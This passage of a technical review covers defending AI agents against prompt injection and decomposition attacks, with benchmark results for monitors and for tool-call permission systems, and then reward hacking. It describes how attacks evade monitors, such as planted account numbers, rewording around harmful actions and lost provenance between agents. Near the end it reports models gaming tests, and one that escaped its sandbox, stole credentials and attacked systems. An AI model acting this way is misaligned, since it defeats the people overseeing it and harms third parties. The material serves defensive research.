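Spreading the steps over several companies creates the same problem, since no company holds the whole record. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past queries for ones that share a hidden goal, even if worded differently. The paper acknowledges that this would leave gaps when queries are split across providers, accounts or anonymous sessions, and that the service would have to keep and search sensitive histories. It recommends the method for choosing cases to review, not as a complete defence.

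The problem is easier when one company's agents divide the work among themselves. Each sub-agent may see only a step that looks harmless, but Pramod and colleagues point out that the agent giving the orders has sent out every step. A monitor that reads that agent's record can see the whole series.

### Judging what the agent does

A monitor can have the whole conversation in view and still judge the wrong thing. Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to compare monitors that judge text with monitors that judge the agent's actions. It contains about 6,200 traces, which are records of the messages between a user, an agent and the agent's tools:

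- 1,165 multi-step tasks, of which 582 are decomposition attacks, plus another version of each attack with harmless requests mixed in;
- 2,828 traces with a prompt injection in a tool's output, of which the agent obeys the injection in 1,881 and ignores it in 947;
- 1,644 copies of decomposition attacks that end with the agent refusing to continue.

The tasks come from earlier benchmarks. Gemma 4 wrote almost all of the agent's messages and simulated the tools.

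The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them general language models with different instructions. Each monitor scores messages in a trace for suspicion from 1 to 10, and the highest score becomes the trace's overall score. The table gives the AUROC of six configurations with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
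| The agent's current message | The action in it | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The whole conversation | The intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The whole conversation | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Quotes that a first model picks from the conversation | How suspicious the agent is | 0.953 | 0.990 |
| User messages and tool outputs only | Whether the goal is harmful | 0.945 | 0.511 |
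| The same, plus the agent's messages | The agent's latest action | 0.911 | 0.852 |

The monitor that judges the intent of the tasks scores best on decomposition but close to chance on injection. The hostile instruction appears in every injection trace, including the harmless ones, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction gives a high score whether or not the agent obeys it. The intent monitor gave 63% of the harmless traces the maximum score of 10.

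The two monitors that do badly on injection fail for different reasons. One reads only what reaches the agent, so it has no information about what the agent does next. The other also reads the agent's messages, but it is instructed to assess the tasks. Instructing it to assess the agent's current action instead, with the same conversation in view, raised AUROC from 0.521 to 0.985. As with Xu's leak monitors, a sentence or two of instruction made the monitor use information it already had. On decomposition, the change lowered AUROC by only 0.008.

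The pattern held for other models. On injection, the intent monitor scored between 0.50 and 0.71 with nine models, while the action monitor scored between 0.81 and 0.99. Small models did worst at judging actions. Guard models were also less accurate on injection than on decomposition. Llama Guard 4 fell from 0.913 to 0.803, and Qwen3Guard from 0.897 to 0.634. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's own list of harms made no difference on injection. Its original list sorts harmful content into categories, and none of them covers an agent obeying an instruction that its user never gave.

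Reading incoming text can still be useful when the AUROC is near chance. All 947 harmless injection traces contain a real attack, and many defenders would want to know about an attack even if the agent ignored it. Warning the agent about hostile text, as the scanner in Claude Code does, is a different job from deciding whether to stop an action. The result shows that a monitor built for warning can't make that decision. It is also weak evidence about false alarms on ordinary traffic, which rarely contains an injection.

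Judging actions works only if harmful actions look different from harmless ones. In a small test, Pramod and colleagues had a model try to get past the monitors by rewording the text around the harmful actions, without changing the actions themselves. The model got past the action monitor, set at its normal threshold, on 1 of 40 decomposition traces and none of 40 injection traces. The researchers contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, where the agent is the adversary and its actions are chosen to fit a cover story. There, 20 of 40 attacks always escaped a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate.

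### When the alarm comes

A monitor needs to stop an agent before it sends stolen data, but stopping every long task at the first message would make the agent useless. Pramod and colleagues mark a harm window in each harmful trace, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the action that carries out the final goal. In one trace of 72 messages, the window runs from message 25 to message 68, so an alarm at message 14 is early and one at 71 is late. A monitor gets interval credit for a trace only if its first alarm falls inside the window. The median window is 10 messages long for decomposition but only 2 for injection.

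The next table allows each monitor a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

| Monitor | Recall, decomposition | Interval credit, decomposition | Interval credit, injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, action | 78% | 33% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, intent | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation, action | 94% | 43% | 95% |
| Selected quotes | 93% | 50% | 90% |
| User messages and tool outputs only | 94% | 14% | No usable threshold |

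A monitor can have a high AUROC and poor timing because AUROC depends only on the highest score in each trace, not on where that score occurs. A monitor that raised the alarm at the first message of every harmful trace, and never on a harmless one, would have a perfect AUROC but no interval credit.

The threshold also affects timing. Suppose the window runs from message 30 to message 45, and a monitor's score is 6 at message 20, 9 at message 40 and low elsewhere. With a threshold of 5, the first alarm comes too early, at message 20. With a threshold of 8, it comes on time, at message 40, and with a threshold of 10 there is no alarm. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it can reduce interval credit by making the first alarm come too early. A defender who chooses a threshold for recall may therefore get bad timing without noticing.

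Nearly all the lost credit came from early alarms. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 were reactions to preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message, which the labeling rules place before the window. Two more fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was a plain mistake. A human reviewer might welcome most of these alarms, but they do more damage if each one automatically ends the task, since an agent may draft something and never send it.

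Some differences between monitors are also less meaningful than they look. On decomposition, the action monitor's advantage in timing is mostly a difference of one message. The intent monitor often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent agreed to it, and so received no credit. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raised its credit from 17% to 41%, close to the action monitor's 43%.

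The credits in the table are also optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same traces they used for scoring. When thresholds were set on separate harmless traces, the action monitor's credit on decomposition averaged 26%, below the 33% for the monitor that reads only the current message. The injection results barely changed. The evidence for judging actions is therefore strong for detecting obedience to an injection but weak for timing an alarm during a decomposition attack.

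At a more realistic false-positive rate of 2%, five of the six combinations of the three main monitors and two kinds of attack had no usable threshold with Gemma 4. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model marked where harm began in the decomposition traces, and a second model chose exactly the same message in only 27 of 40.

### When the agent refuses

Each copy that ends in a refusal has the same messages as a harmful trace up to a chosen point, where the agent declines to continue. If the agent declines at the first harmful step, it has done nothing that the labels count as harmful, so Pramod and colleagues treat any alarm on that copy as a false positive.

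With Gemma 4, the intent monitor flagged 95% of these traces and gave the refusal itself an average score of 9.3 out of 10. The refusals briefly name the concern, for example that the tasks seem to enable fraud, and the monitor treats this as evidence of harmful intent. Feng and colleagues found the opposite error, in which a guard treated refusal wording as a sign of safety, but neither monitor was responding to what the model had done.

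The action monitor gave the refusals the lowest possible score but still flagged 47% of the traces, because it had already flagged the agent's preparation and a later refusal could not cancel that flag. The single-message monitor flagged 28%. Across most models, monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these traces, several times the 10% allowed on ordinary harmless ones.

Whether these alarms are errors depends on what the monitor is for. If its job is to stop harmful actions, they waste reviewers' time, because the agent was about to stop by itself. If the company also wants to find people who misuse its service, an alarm may be useful, because the user made the same requests whether or not the agent agreed to them. A company that wants both could keep the two scores separate and use the action score to decide whether to block the agent and the intent score to decide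 whether to review the account.

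## What does a check on an agent's tool calls need to look at?

A monitor that judges an agent's actions instead of the text around them still needs to check the details of each action, such as who receives a payment. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. An attacker plants a different account number in another document, and the agent pays that account. The tool and the amount are as expected, but the recipient is wrong. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a similar payment to explain why checking the choice of tool is not enough.

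### Five properties of one payment

A tool call contains the tool's name and its arguments, the values the agent fills in, such as a recipient and an amount. A monitor can also record where each argument came from, which steps of the task are complete, and how often the agent has used the same permission. The table compares the ordinary payment with five harmful calls.

| Call | Tool | Amount | Source of the account number | Stage of the task | Earlier payments |
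|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | Payment | $100 | The bill | Delivery confirmed | 0 |
| Agent emails private files to a stranger | Email | None | None | Delivery confirmed | 0 |
| Agent pays the attacker's account | Payment | $100 | Another document | Delivery confirmed | 0 |
| Agent pays too early | Payment | $100 | The bill | Delivery not confirmed | 0 |
| Agent pays twice | Payment | $100 | The bill | Delivery confirmed | 1 |
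| Agent pays a bill that the attacker has altered | Payment | $100 | The bill | Delivery confirmed | 0 |

A check on the tool's name catches the email but allows all the payments. To check an argument's value, the monitor needs something to compare it with. The request gives the amount, so the monitor can require exactly $100. It doesn't give the account number, only which document contains it, so the monitor has to check the value and its source together. The early payment and the second payment have the right values from the right source, so to catch them the monitor must track the task's progress and count payments.

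The altered bill matches the ordinary payment in every column, so a monitor that checks all five properties can't tell them apart. It would need to check another property, such as whether the company has paid this account before.

### Writing the permission down

ToolFence turns the user's request into a list of specific permissions, which Li and colleagues call capabilities. A language model writes the list before the agent reads any outside content. This model receives only the request and trusted descriptions of the tools, so hostile text in a web page or email can't influence the list.

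Each capability names a tool, the kind of effect it may have (such as reading, communicating or paying), the stage of the task and the number of permitted uses. It also sets a rule, called a binding, for each argument:

- The value must exactly match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- The value must appear in the output of a named source that the agent has consulted during this task.
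- The agent may choose the value freely, because the argument is not sensitive.

An ordinary program, not a language model, then checks every call the agent proposes. It allows a call only if

the stage is right, and the tool and effect match, and every binding holds, and at least one use is left.

A call must meet all four conditions, so each added condition can only reduce the number of calls that pass, harmful or harmless. The program also reserves a use before the call runs, so that two simultaneous calls can't both take the last one.

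Text that a tool returns can supply a value for an argument but can't create a permission. This rule is too strict for some tasks, because the first list of permissions may omit a necessary step, such as searching a drive for the file the user wants to send. A separate language model then reviews the missing permission. It receives the request, the tool and the required source of each argument, but not the proposed values, which the program checks later.

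### How much the argument check adds

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on several benchmarks, including AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. AgentDojo pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals, giving 629 pairs. The researchers compared the tool calls required by the task and the goal in each pair. In 524 pairs, the attack is "cross-tool", meaning it needs a tool that the user's task does not. In 85 pairs, it is "within-tool", meaning it uses only tools that the task needs, but with different arguments. The other 20 fit neither description.

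A perfect list of permitted tools for each task could therefore stop 86% of the classified attacks without checking any arguments. But within-tool attacks are 42 of the 144 banking pairs (29%), so a payment service would get much less protection from it than the overall figure suggests. In the tests, a defence that limits the agent to relevant tools did noticeably worse on within-tool attacks than on cross-tool ones.

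No AgentDojo attack succeeded against ToolFence with any of the four models tested. With Qwen3-max, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, and the completion rate for harmless tasks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. Two other defences, CaMeL and AttriGuard, also stopped every attack, so AgentDojo can't show which of the three is most secure.

Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used Llama 3.3 70B and a harder benchmark, with attacks hidden in tool outputs and the agent's stored memory.

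| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Language-model reviews per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 |
| Without argument bindings | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 |
| Without new permissions during a task | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 |
| Language model judges every call instead | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 |

Without bindings, the remaining checks roughly halved attack success, from 45.4% to 24.0%. Adding the bindings reduced it to 5.1% and lowered the share of completed tasks by less than one percentage point. A language model that compared every call and its arguments with the request did nearly as well, at 7.0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the arguments with the request, and much less from using fixed rules to do so. The fixed rules mainly save time. The full system took 1.8 times as long as the undefended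 agent, while the version that judges every call with a language model took 3.6 times as long.

### Why the biggest drops can mislead

A second test added the checks in sequence. Li and colleagues collected calls that a small model, Qwen3-8B, proposed on banking tasks and on tasks with poisoned memory. They then counted how many of 285 unauthorised calls passed.

| Checks in force | Unauthorised calls accepted | Share accepted | Newly blocked |
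|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 254 | 89.1% | 31 |
| Tool and source | 231 | 81.1% | 23 |
| Tool, source and stage | 118 | 41.4% | 113 |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 5 | 1.8% | 113 |

The size of each drop depends on how many cases of each kind the test contains, so the drops don't show that the stage of the task and the number of uses each matter about five times as much as the source. Li and colleagues constructed cases in which the agent uses a permission at the wrong stage or after it has run out, and added them to the calls they had collected. The two equal counts suggest that they built 113 of each. If so, the results for the other 59 cases are very different. The tool check blocks 31 of them, and the source check blocks 23 of the remaining 28.

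The test is still good evidence that each check catches something the earlier ones miss. The checks also raised no false alarms on 227 legitimate calls, but the researchers had added matched legitimate calls to this group too, so false alarms may be more common in real work. On separate harmless banking tasks, the completion rate fell from 41.7% with only the tool check to 39.6% with all four.

All five calls that still passed came from one banking task, in which the user's own request contains the attacker's account number and describes it as belonging to a "new landlord". The source check works correctly here, because the number did come from the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists the same weakness, trust in the user's initial prompt, as one of three gaps in another defence.

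ToolFence was much weaker against long attacks. The AgentLAB benchmark spreads hostile text over search results, emails, calendars and files, so that the harmful step becomes possible only after several legitimate ones. ToolFence reduced attack success from 76.3% to 29.4% with Qwen3-max, from 82.1% to 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B, and from 78.4% to 20.1% with GPT-4.1-mini. These were the best results of any defence tested. However, the benchmark's attacks were optimised in advance against a different model, so attackers who adapted to ToolFence might do better.

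Li and colleagues give two explanations. Attackers can plant false options in the records the agent is supposed to consult, as in the case of the altered bill. They can also make a harmful step seem necessary, so that the reviewing model grants too broad a permission, which the program then enforces as written. Removing the reviewer made little difference to attack success in the earlier test, but that test did not use these long attacks.

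### Labels for trust and confidentiality

ToolFence ties each sensitive argument to a particular value or source. Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, uses broader labels that follow data wherever it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a version built at Microsoft for AI agents.

Each piece of data has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. A result made from several pieces is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

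Two rules then govern the agent's tool calls:

1. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to call the tool and all the arguments are trusted.
2. The agent may send information to a group R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people who may read that information.

The agent could email the summary to Ben but not to Dan. The second rule limits the damage from a prompt injection by keeping information away from people who have no right to it, though the injection can still influence the agent. The first rule covers actions that do harm without leaking anything, such as a payment.

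Once the agent reads an untrusted email, the system must label everything the agent writes afterwards as untrusted, because it is hard to tell which words in a model's input shaped its output. The first rule then blocks nearly every consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and giving the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the text on without reading it, or ask a second model, which has no tools, to extract something from it.

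The following table gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES with rules | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, these results average 81%, 45% and 62%. Hiding untrusted text in variables therefore recovered nearly half of the tasks lost to the rules. Many banking tasks failed because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent.

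In Costa and colleagues' main security test, no genuine prompt injection succeeded with the rules in force, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without rules. But they had labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear.

The rule they applied to payments was also weaker than the first rule above. It checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but ignored the labels on the arguments. Suppose the agent stores the bill in a variable, the second model extracts the account number, and the agent pays that account without reading the number. The payment passes because the decision to pay came from the user, regardless of which account number is on the bill. The first rule would block this payment, but it would also block payment of every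 legitimate bill whose details come from an untrusted file. Designers can set different rules for different arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in a message. This works well when the user specifies the recipient, but it doesn't help when the recipient is specified only in the bill.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading even more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, without tools, extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy and allows or denies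 the call.

Hostile text can change a value in the program or affect which of its existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step. This limit stops most cross-tool attacks. Stopping within-tool attacks requires a policy on arguments. For payments, Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets the program send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount derives from untrusted data.

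Policies of this kind can also block harmless work. In another of their examples, a program reads messages in a channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends him the time of a meeting. The address comes from untrusted text, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the message even if the address is correct and the user wants Bob to receive it.

CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before it runs, which can enforce rules about order, such as getting approval before cutting a computer off from the network. The agent can then repair a faulty plan before running any of it. The check may reject some safe programs because it assumes, for simplicity, that loops can end after any number of rounds.

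CaMeL's main drawback is that agents using it complete fewer tasks. With Qwen3-max, Li and colleagues found that it reduced completion of harmless AgentDojo tasks from 66.3% to 43.1%. On a sample of 200 cases, CaMeL took nearly 13 times as long as the undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.6 times as long. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own defence. Both comparisons come from developers of rival systems who had to adapt CaMeL's code, so they may understate its performance.

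*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which builds on CaMeL, reports a more favourable result. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are evidently better at writing a program for data they haven't read. However, the experiments included no policies on tool-call arguments, so the 13.4-point drop comes from planning in advance, and rules about recipients could increase it.

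Small models have much more trouble. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open models, most with between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of cases. Its alternative allows changes only to recipients, amounts, objects and destinations that the user has stated, so the agent's model doesn't have to write any rules. It completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 27.2% for CaMeL, and used 18% as many tokens. The restriction is sensible for an agent with a weak model, but it prevents the agent from paying a recipient named only in a bill.

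Records of where data came from can also get lost when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent reads a database, another sends messages, and a third gives them both instructions. CaMeL protected each agent. The third agent put a summary of the database text into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treats the instructions it receives as trusted. Hostile text from the database became part of a trusted request, and the messaging agent sent private data to an outsider.

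In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. All the remaining successful attacks involved this loss of provenance. Sending instructions and data through separate channels, with the labels attached, reduced the rate to zero. The 12.9% average comes mostly from two older models. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the test is weak evidence of how well CaMeL would withstand stronger attacks.

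### A lookup that resembles an attack

The message to Bob is an example of a wider problem, because agents often need outside information to do what the user wants. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool. The tool's output influences the payment, but the user chose the recipient.

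Some monitors look for attacks by measuring this influence. Ahad and colleagues examined a method that removes each part of the agent's input in turn and measures how much less likely the proposed action becomes. If the action depends more on outside content than on the user's request, the monitor treats it as suspicious. The code for one such monitor, CausalArmor, was unavailable, so they reconstructed its score from a published description.

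They then built 24 matched cases covering payments, emails, calendar invitations and new members of a Slack channel. In each case the user's permission, the action and its effect stayed the same, but a required value, such as Alice's account number, came from a legitimate tool instead of the user. The score moved in the suspicious direction in all 24 cases, with both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. For comparison, they also changed the action to an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice.

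The score responds to real attacks, because unauthorised actions looked more suspicious on average than authorised ones that used a tool. But moving the value from the user to the tool shifted the score further on average than making the action unauthorised, and did so in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama and 14 with Gemma. Nearly all of the shift came from the moved value, so the score measured influence correctly, but it was a poor measure of permission because a legitimate lookup also strongly influences the action.

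Ahad and colleagues followed this problem through to the decisions of three kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | Authorised actions flagged or blocked | Unauthorised actions flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score, Llama, threshold at zero | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Influence score, Llama, no authorised action flagged | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Influence score, Gemma, no authorised action flagged | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
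| AgentWatcher, outside text agrees with the user | 4 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| AgentWatcher, outside text contradicts the user | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| AttriGuard | 113 of 240 | 87 of 240 |

No threshold on the influence score separated the two groups well. A threshold that avoided every false alarm missed 75% of unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

AgentWatcher uses a language model to judge the most influential text against written rules. It did well when the outside text agreed with the user. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged every action, even when the agent had ignored the text and done what the user wanted. The monitors that reacted to a hostile instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it made the same error. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 16% to zero but also reduced the task completion rate from 60%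 to 28%.

AttriGuard reruns the agent with the influence of outside content weakened. If the agent proposes exactly the same call again, the call passes automatically. Otherwise, it usually gets a closer review, which blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it examined and 66% of the authorised ones. But 57.5% of unauthorised calls passed automatically, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones. As a result, AttriGuard blocked a smaller share of unauthorised calls than of authorised ones overall, although with only 24 underlying cases the difference could be due to chance.

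Despite these results, AttriGuard stopped every AgentDojo attack in Li and colleagues' tests, and the agent it protected still completed most of the harmless tasks that the undefended agent did. Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard from start to finish on 14 tasks, with outside text that contradicted the user. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 2 of 70 runs, down from 17 without AttriGuard. They had predicted that AttriGuard would also make the outcomes that users wanted less common, but those rose from 38 to 47, a difference that could be due to chance.

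The results are better partly because an agent can continue after a block. When AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases, but it never recovered in the nine cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorised call. A defender should therefore measure both what a monitor blocks and how the run ends.

The 24 cases were built to isolate one change, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents face it in practice. The situation does occur in ordinary benchmark tasks. Among 29 consequential decisions with no attack, the user's request was the stronger influence in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the required value, but in only 17% of those where the agent had to look it up.

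### Influence, origin and authority

Five payments show how the three properties can differ. In the first four, the user has asked the agent to pay Alice, but in the fourth an attacker interferes with the request.

| Payment | Did outside content influence it? | Origin of the account number | Did the user permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Alice, whose number the user gives | No | The user | Yes |
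| To Alice, whose number the agent looks up | Yes | The bank's records | Yes |
| To Bob, whose number the agent picks by mistake | Yes | The bank's records | No |
| To Mallory, whose number is in a planted email | Yes | The email | No |
| To the false landlord, whose number the user gives | No | The user | Yes, but mistakenly |

Influence describes what changed the agent's behaviour, and it doesn't distinguish the payment to Alice that needed a lookup from the payment to Mallory. Origin does, provided that the monitor records the actual source instead of labelling everything from a tool as untrusted. But that payment to Alice and the mistaken payment to Bob have the same origin, and the user permitted only the payment to Alice. Authority depends on how the action relates to the request, so a monitor can't determine it from a label on the account number alone.

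To judge authority, a monitor needs to know what the user asked for and which sources the user would accept for the missing details. ToolFence's bindings are useful because they record both, but they need to be precise. Bob's number will fail the check if the lookup returns only Alice's record, but it will pass if the lookup returns the whole address book and the binding accepts any number in it.

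Someone or something has to write these bindings, and language models can get them wrong. Xu and colleagues tested three other defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules. The rules let attacks through on 11 to 14 of the 15 models, depending on the defence. Those were mostly small models, but Claude Code's much more capable monitor also misjudged consent in most of the misses Anthropic examined. A system can perfectly enforce the wrong permissions, so defenders need to test how accurately it interprets requests as well as how reliably it blocks calls.

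Even a monitor that interpreted the request perfectly would allow the payment to the false landlord, because the user asked for it. To stop that payment, the monitor would need evidence from outside the conversation about who owns the account.

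## What happens when training optimises against a reward model's favourite property?

Most of the misses described so far needed someone to cause them, such as an attacker who plants an account number. A reward model, whose scores are used to train another model, can fail without an attacker. If some answers have the property that the score depends on but lack the quality it was meant to measure, the trained model tends to learn to produce them. This is called reward hacking, and it is a property-preserving miss because the bad answers keep that property and so score as well as good ones.

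### From preferences to a score

Developers usually train a reward model on preference pairs. For each prompt x, a person or a language model compares two answers and marks one as better (y⁺) and the other as worse (y⁻). The reward model gives each answer a number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for comparisons that dates from 1952, turns the difference between the two numbers, called the margin, into a probability:

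P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(m), where m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

Training minimises the average of the loss −log σ(m), where m is the better answer's score minus the other answer's score. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same, 0.13 when the better answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The loss does not depend on why the better answer is better. If the better answers in most pairs are also longer, a score that rises with length will reduce the loss.

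The finished reward model then scores answers from the model in training, which researchers call the policy. Training usually tries to raise the average score while keeping the policy close to its starting version, π₀. A constant β sets the cost of moving away from π₀, and the ideal result has an exact form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

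### A score made of correctness and length

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for every 100 words. If all the answers in its test data are between 100 and 200 words long, a correct answer scores at least 3 and a wrong one at most 2. The reward model therefore ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and its test accuracy is 100%.

Suppose the policy can give three kinds of answer to a question, one of which is a long, rambling wrong answer that it almost never gives. The table applies the formula above for three values of β.

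| | Correct, 100 words (score 3) | Wrong, 100 words (score 1) | Wrong, 500 words (score 5) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 2.2 |
| β = 1 | 83% | 7% | 10% | 3.1 |
| β = 0.5 | 52% | 1% | 47% | 3.9 |
| β = 0.25 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 5.0 |

As optimisation gets stronger, the average score keeps rising, but accuracy peaks at 83% and then collapses. Mild optimisation improves accuracy because correctness is part of the score, while strong optimisation finds the rare answers that score well on length alone.

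Correct answers of 500 words would score 7, so training would favour them instead if the policy could write them. The damage therefore depends on padding being easier to learn than correctness, which it often is. Raising accuracy by ten percentage points adds 0.2 to the average score, and so does adding 20 words to every answer.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard reward model with another design, InfoRM. The standard model ranked 67.9% of pairs of mathematics solutions correctly, and InfoRM ranked 66.1% correctly. The researchers then trained the same policy against each. The policy solved 66.9% of problems before this training and 67.8% after training against the standard model, but only 48.0% after training against InfoRM, whose predicted rewards diverged sharply from the policy's true accuracy.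 The small difference in ranking accuracy did not predict the difference of almost 20 points after training.

### What real reward models follow

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that topped a standard ranking at the time. To test for length bias, they generated three answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions: a correct one, a wrong one of similar length (both under 200 words on average), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words on average). A reward model that ignores length should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

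None of the five did. An older model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but it usually ranked the correct answer higher once that answer was padded, so it was mostly measuring length. Several newer models had the opposite fault and more often ranked padded correct answers below shorter wrong ones. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the bias towards long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

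When Fein and colleagues added a phrase of doubt to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it expressed doubt, even though the doubt was justified. To test for agreement with users, the researchers took questions on which a reward model had scored the correct answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of these cases.

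RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, measures the combined effect of length and formatting. The better answer is the more elaborately written one in its easy pairs and the less elaborate one in its hard pairs. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model in the standard way from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It ranked 91.3% of the easy pairs correctly but only 41.3% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

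The direction of such a bias depends on the training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred answer was the more polite one. These answers also contained 37% more hedging words than the others. After training, the correlation between the model's margins and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. This model learned to reward hedging, while the models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised it.

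OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how a bias of this kind led ChatGPT to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had used a reward for playful language to train its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, this reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

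The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where the reward never applied. OpenAI attributes this partly to reusing the model's own outputs as training data. The goblin habit is harmless, but a more damaging one could spread the same way if it were rewarded.

### When a program gives the reward

For tasks such as coding, developers often replace the reward model with a program that runs tests on the policy's work. The program checks whether the tests report success, as a proxy for whether the code solves the problem, but tests can report success even when the code doesn't solve it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses coding tasks with deliberate loopholes of this kind. In one, the reward depends on the signal a program gives when it finishes, so code that signals success before any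 test has run earns full reward.

Models don't need instructions to find such loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) put models in four kinds of training game with a hidden flaw, which the models often learned to exploit. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for its Mythos Preview model, the model in one case kept rerunning the same code to get a low measurement by chance, which improved the number without improving the code.

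In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew a model could cheat. They regard the result as a plausible picture of a normal training run without Anthropic's efforts to prevent and detect cheating.

After learning to cheat in training, the model went much further in simulated tests, where it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared well behaved in tests with no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. It seems to have learned to do whatever a grader would reward, which ordinary behavioural tests can easily miss.

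The experiment shows that the harm from a weak check can extend well beyond the tasks the check covers. Because its setup made cheating unusually easy, it doesn't show how often this happens in normal training.

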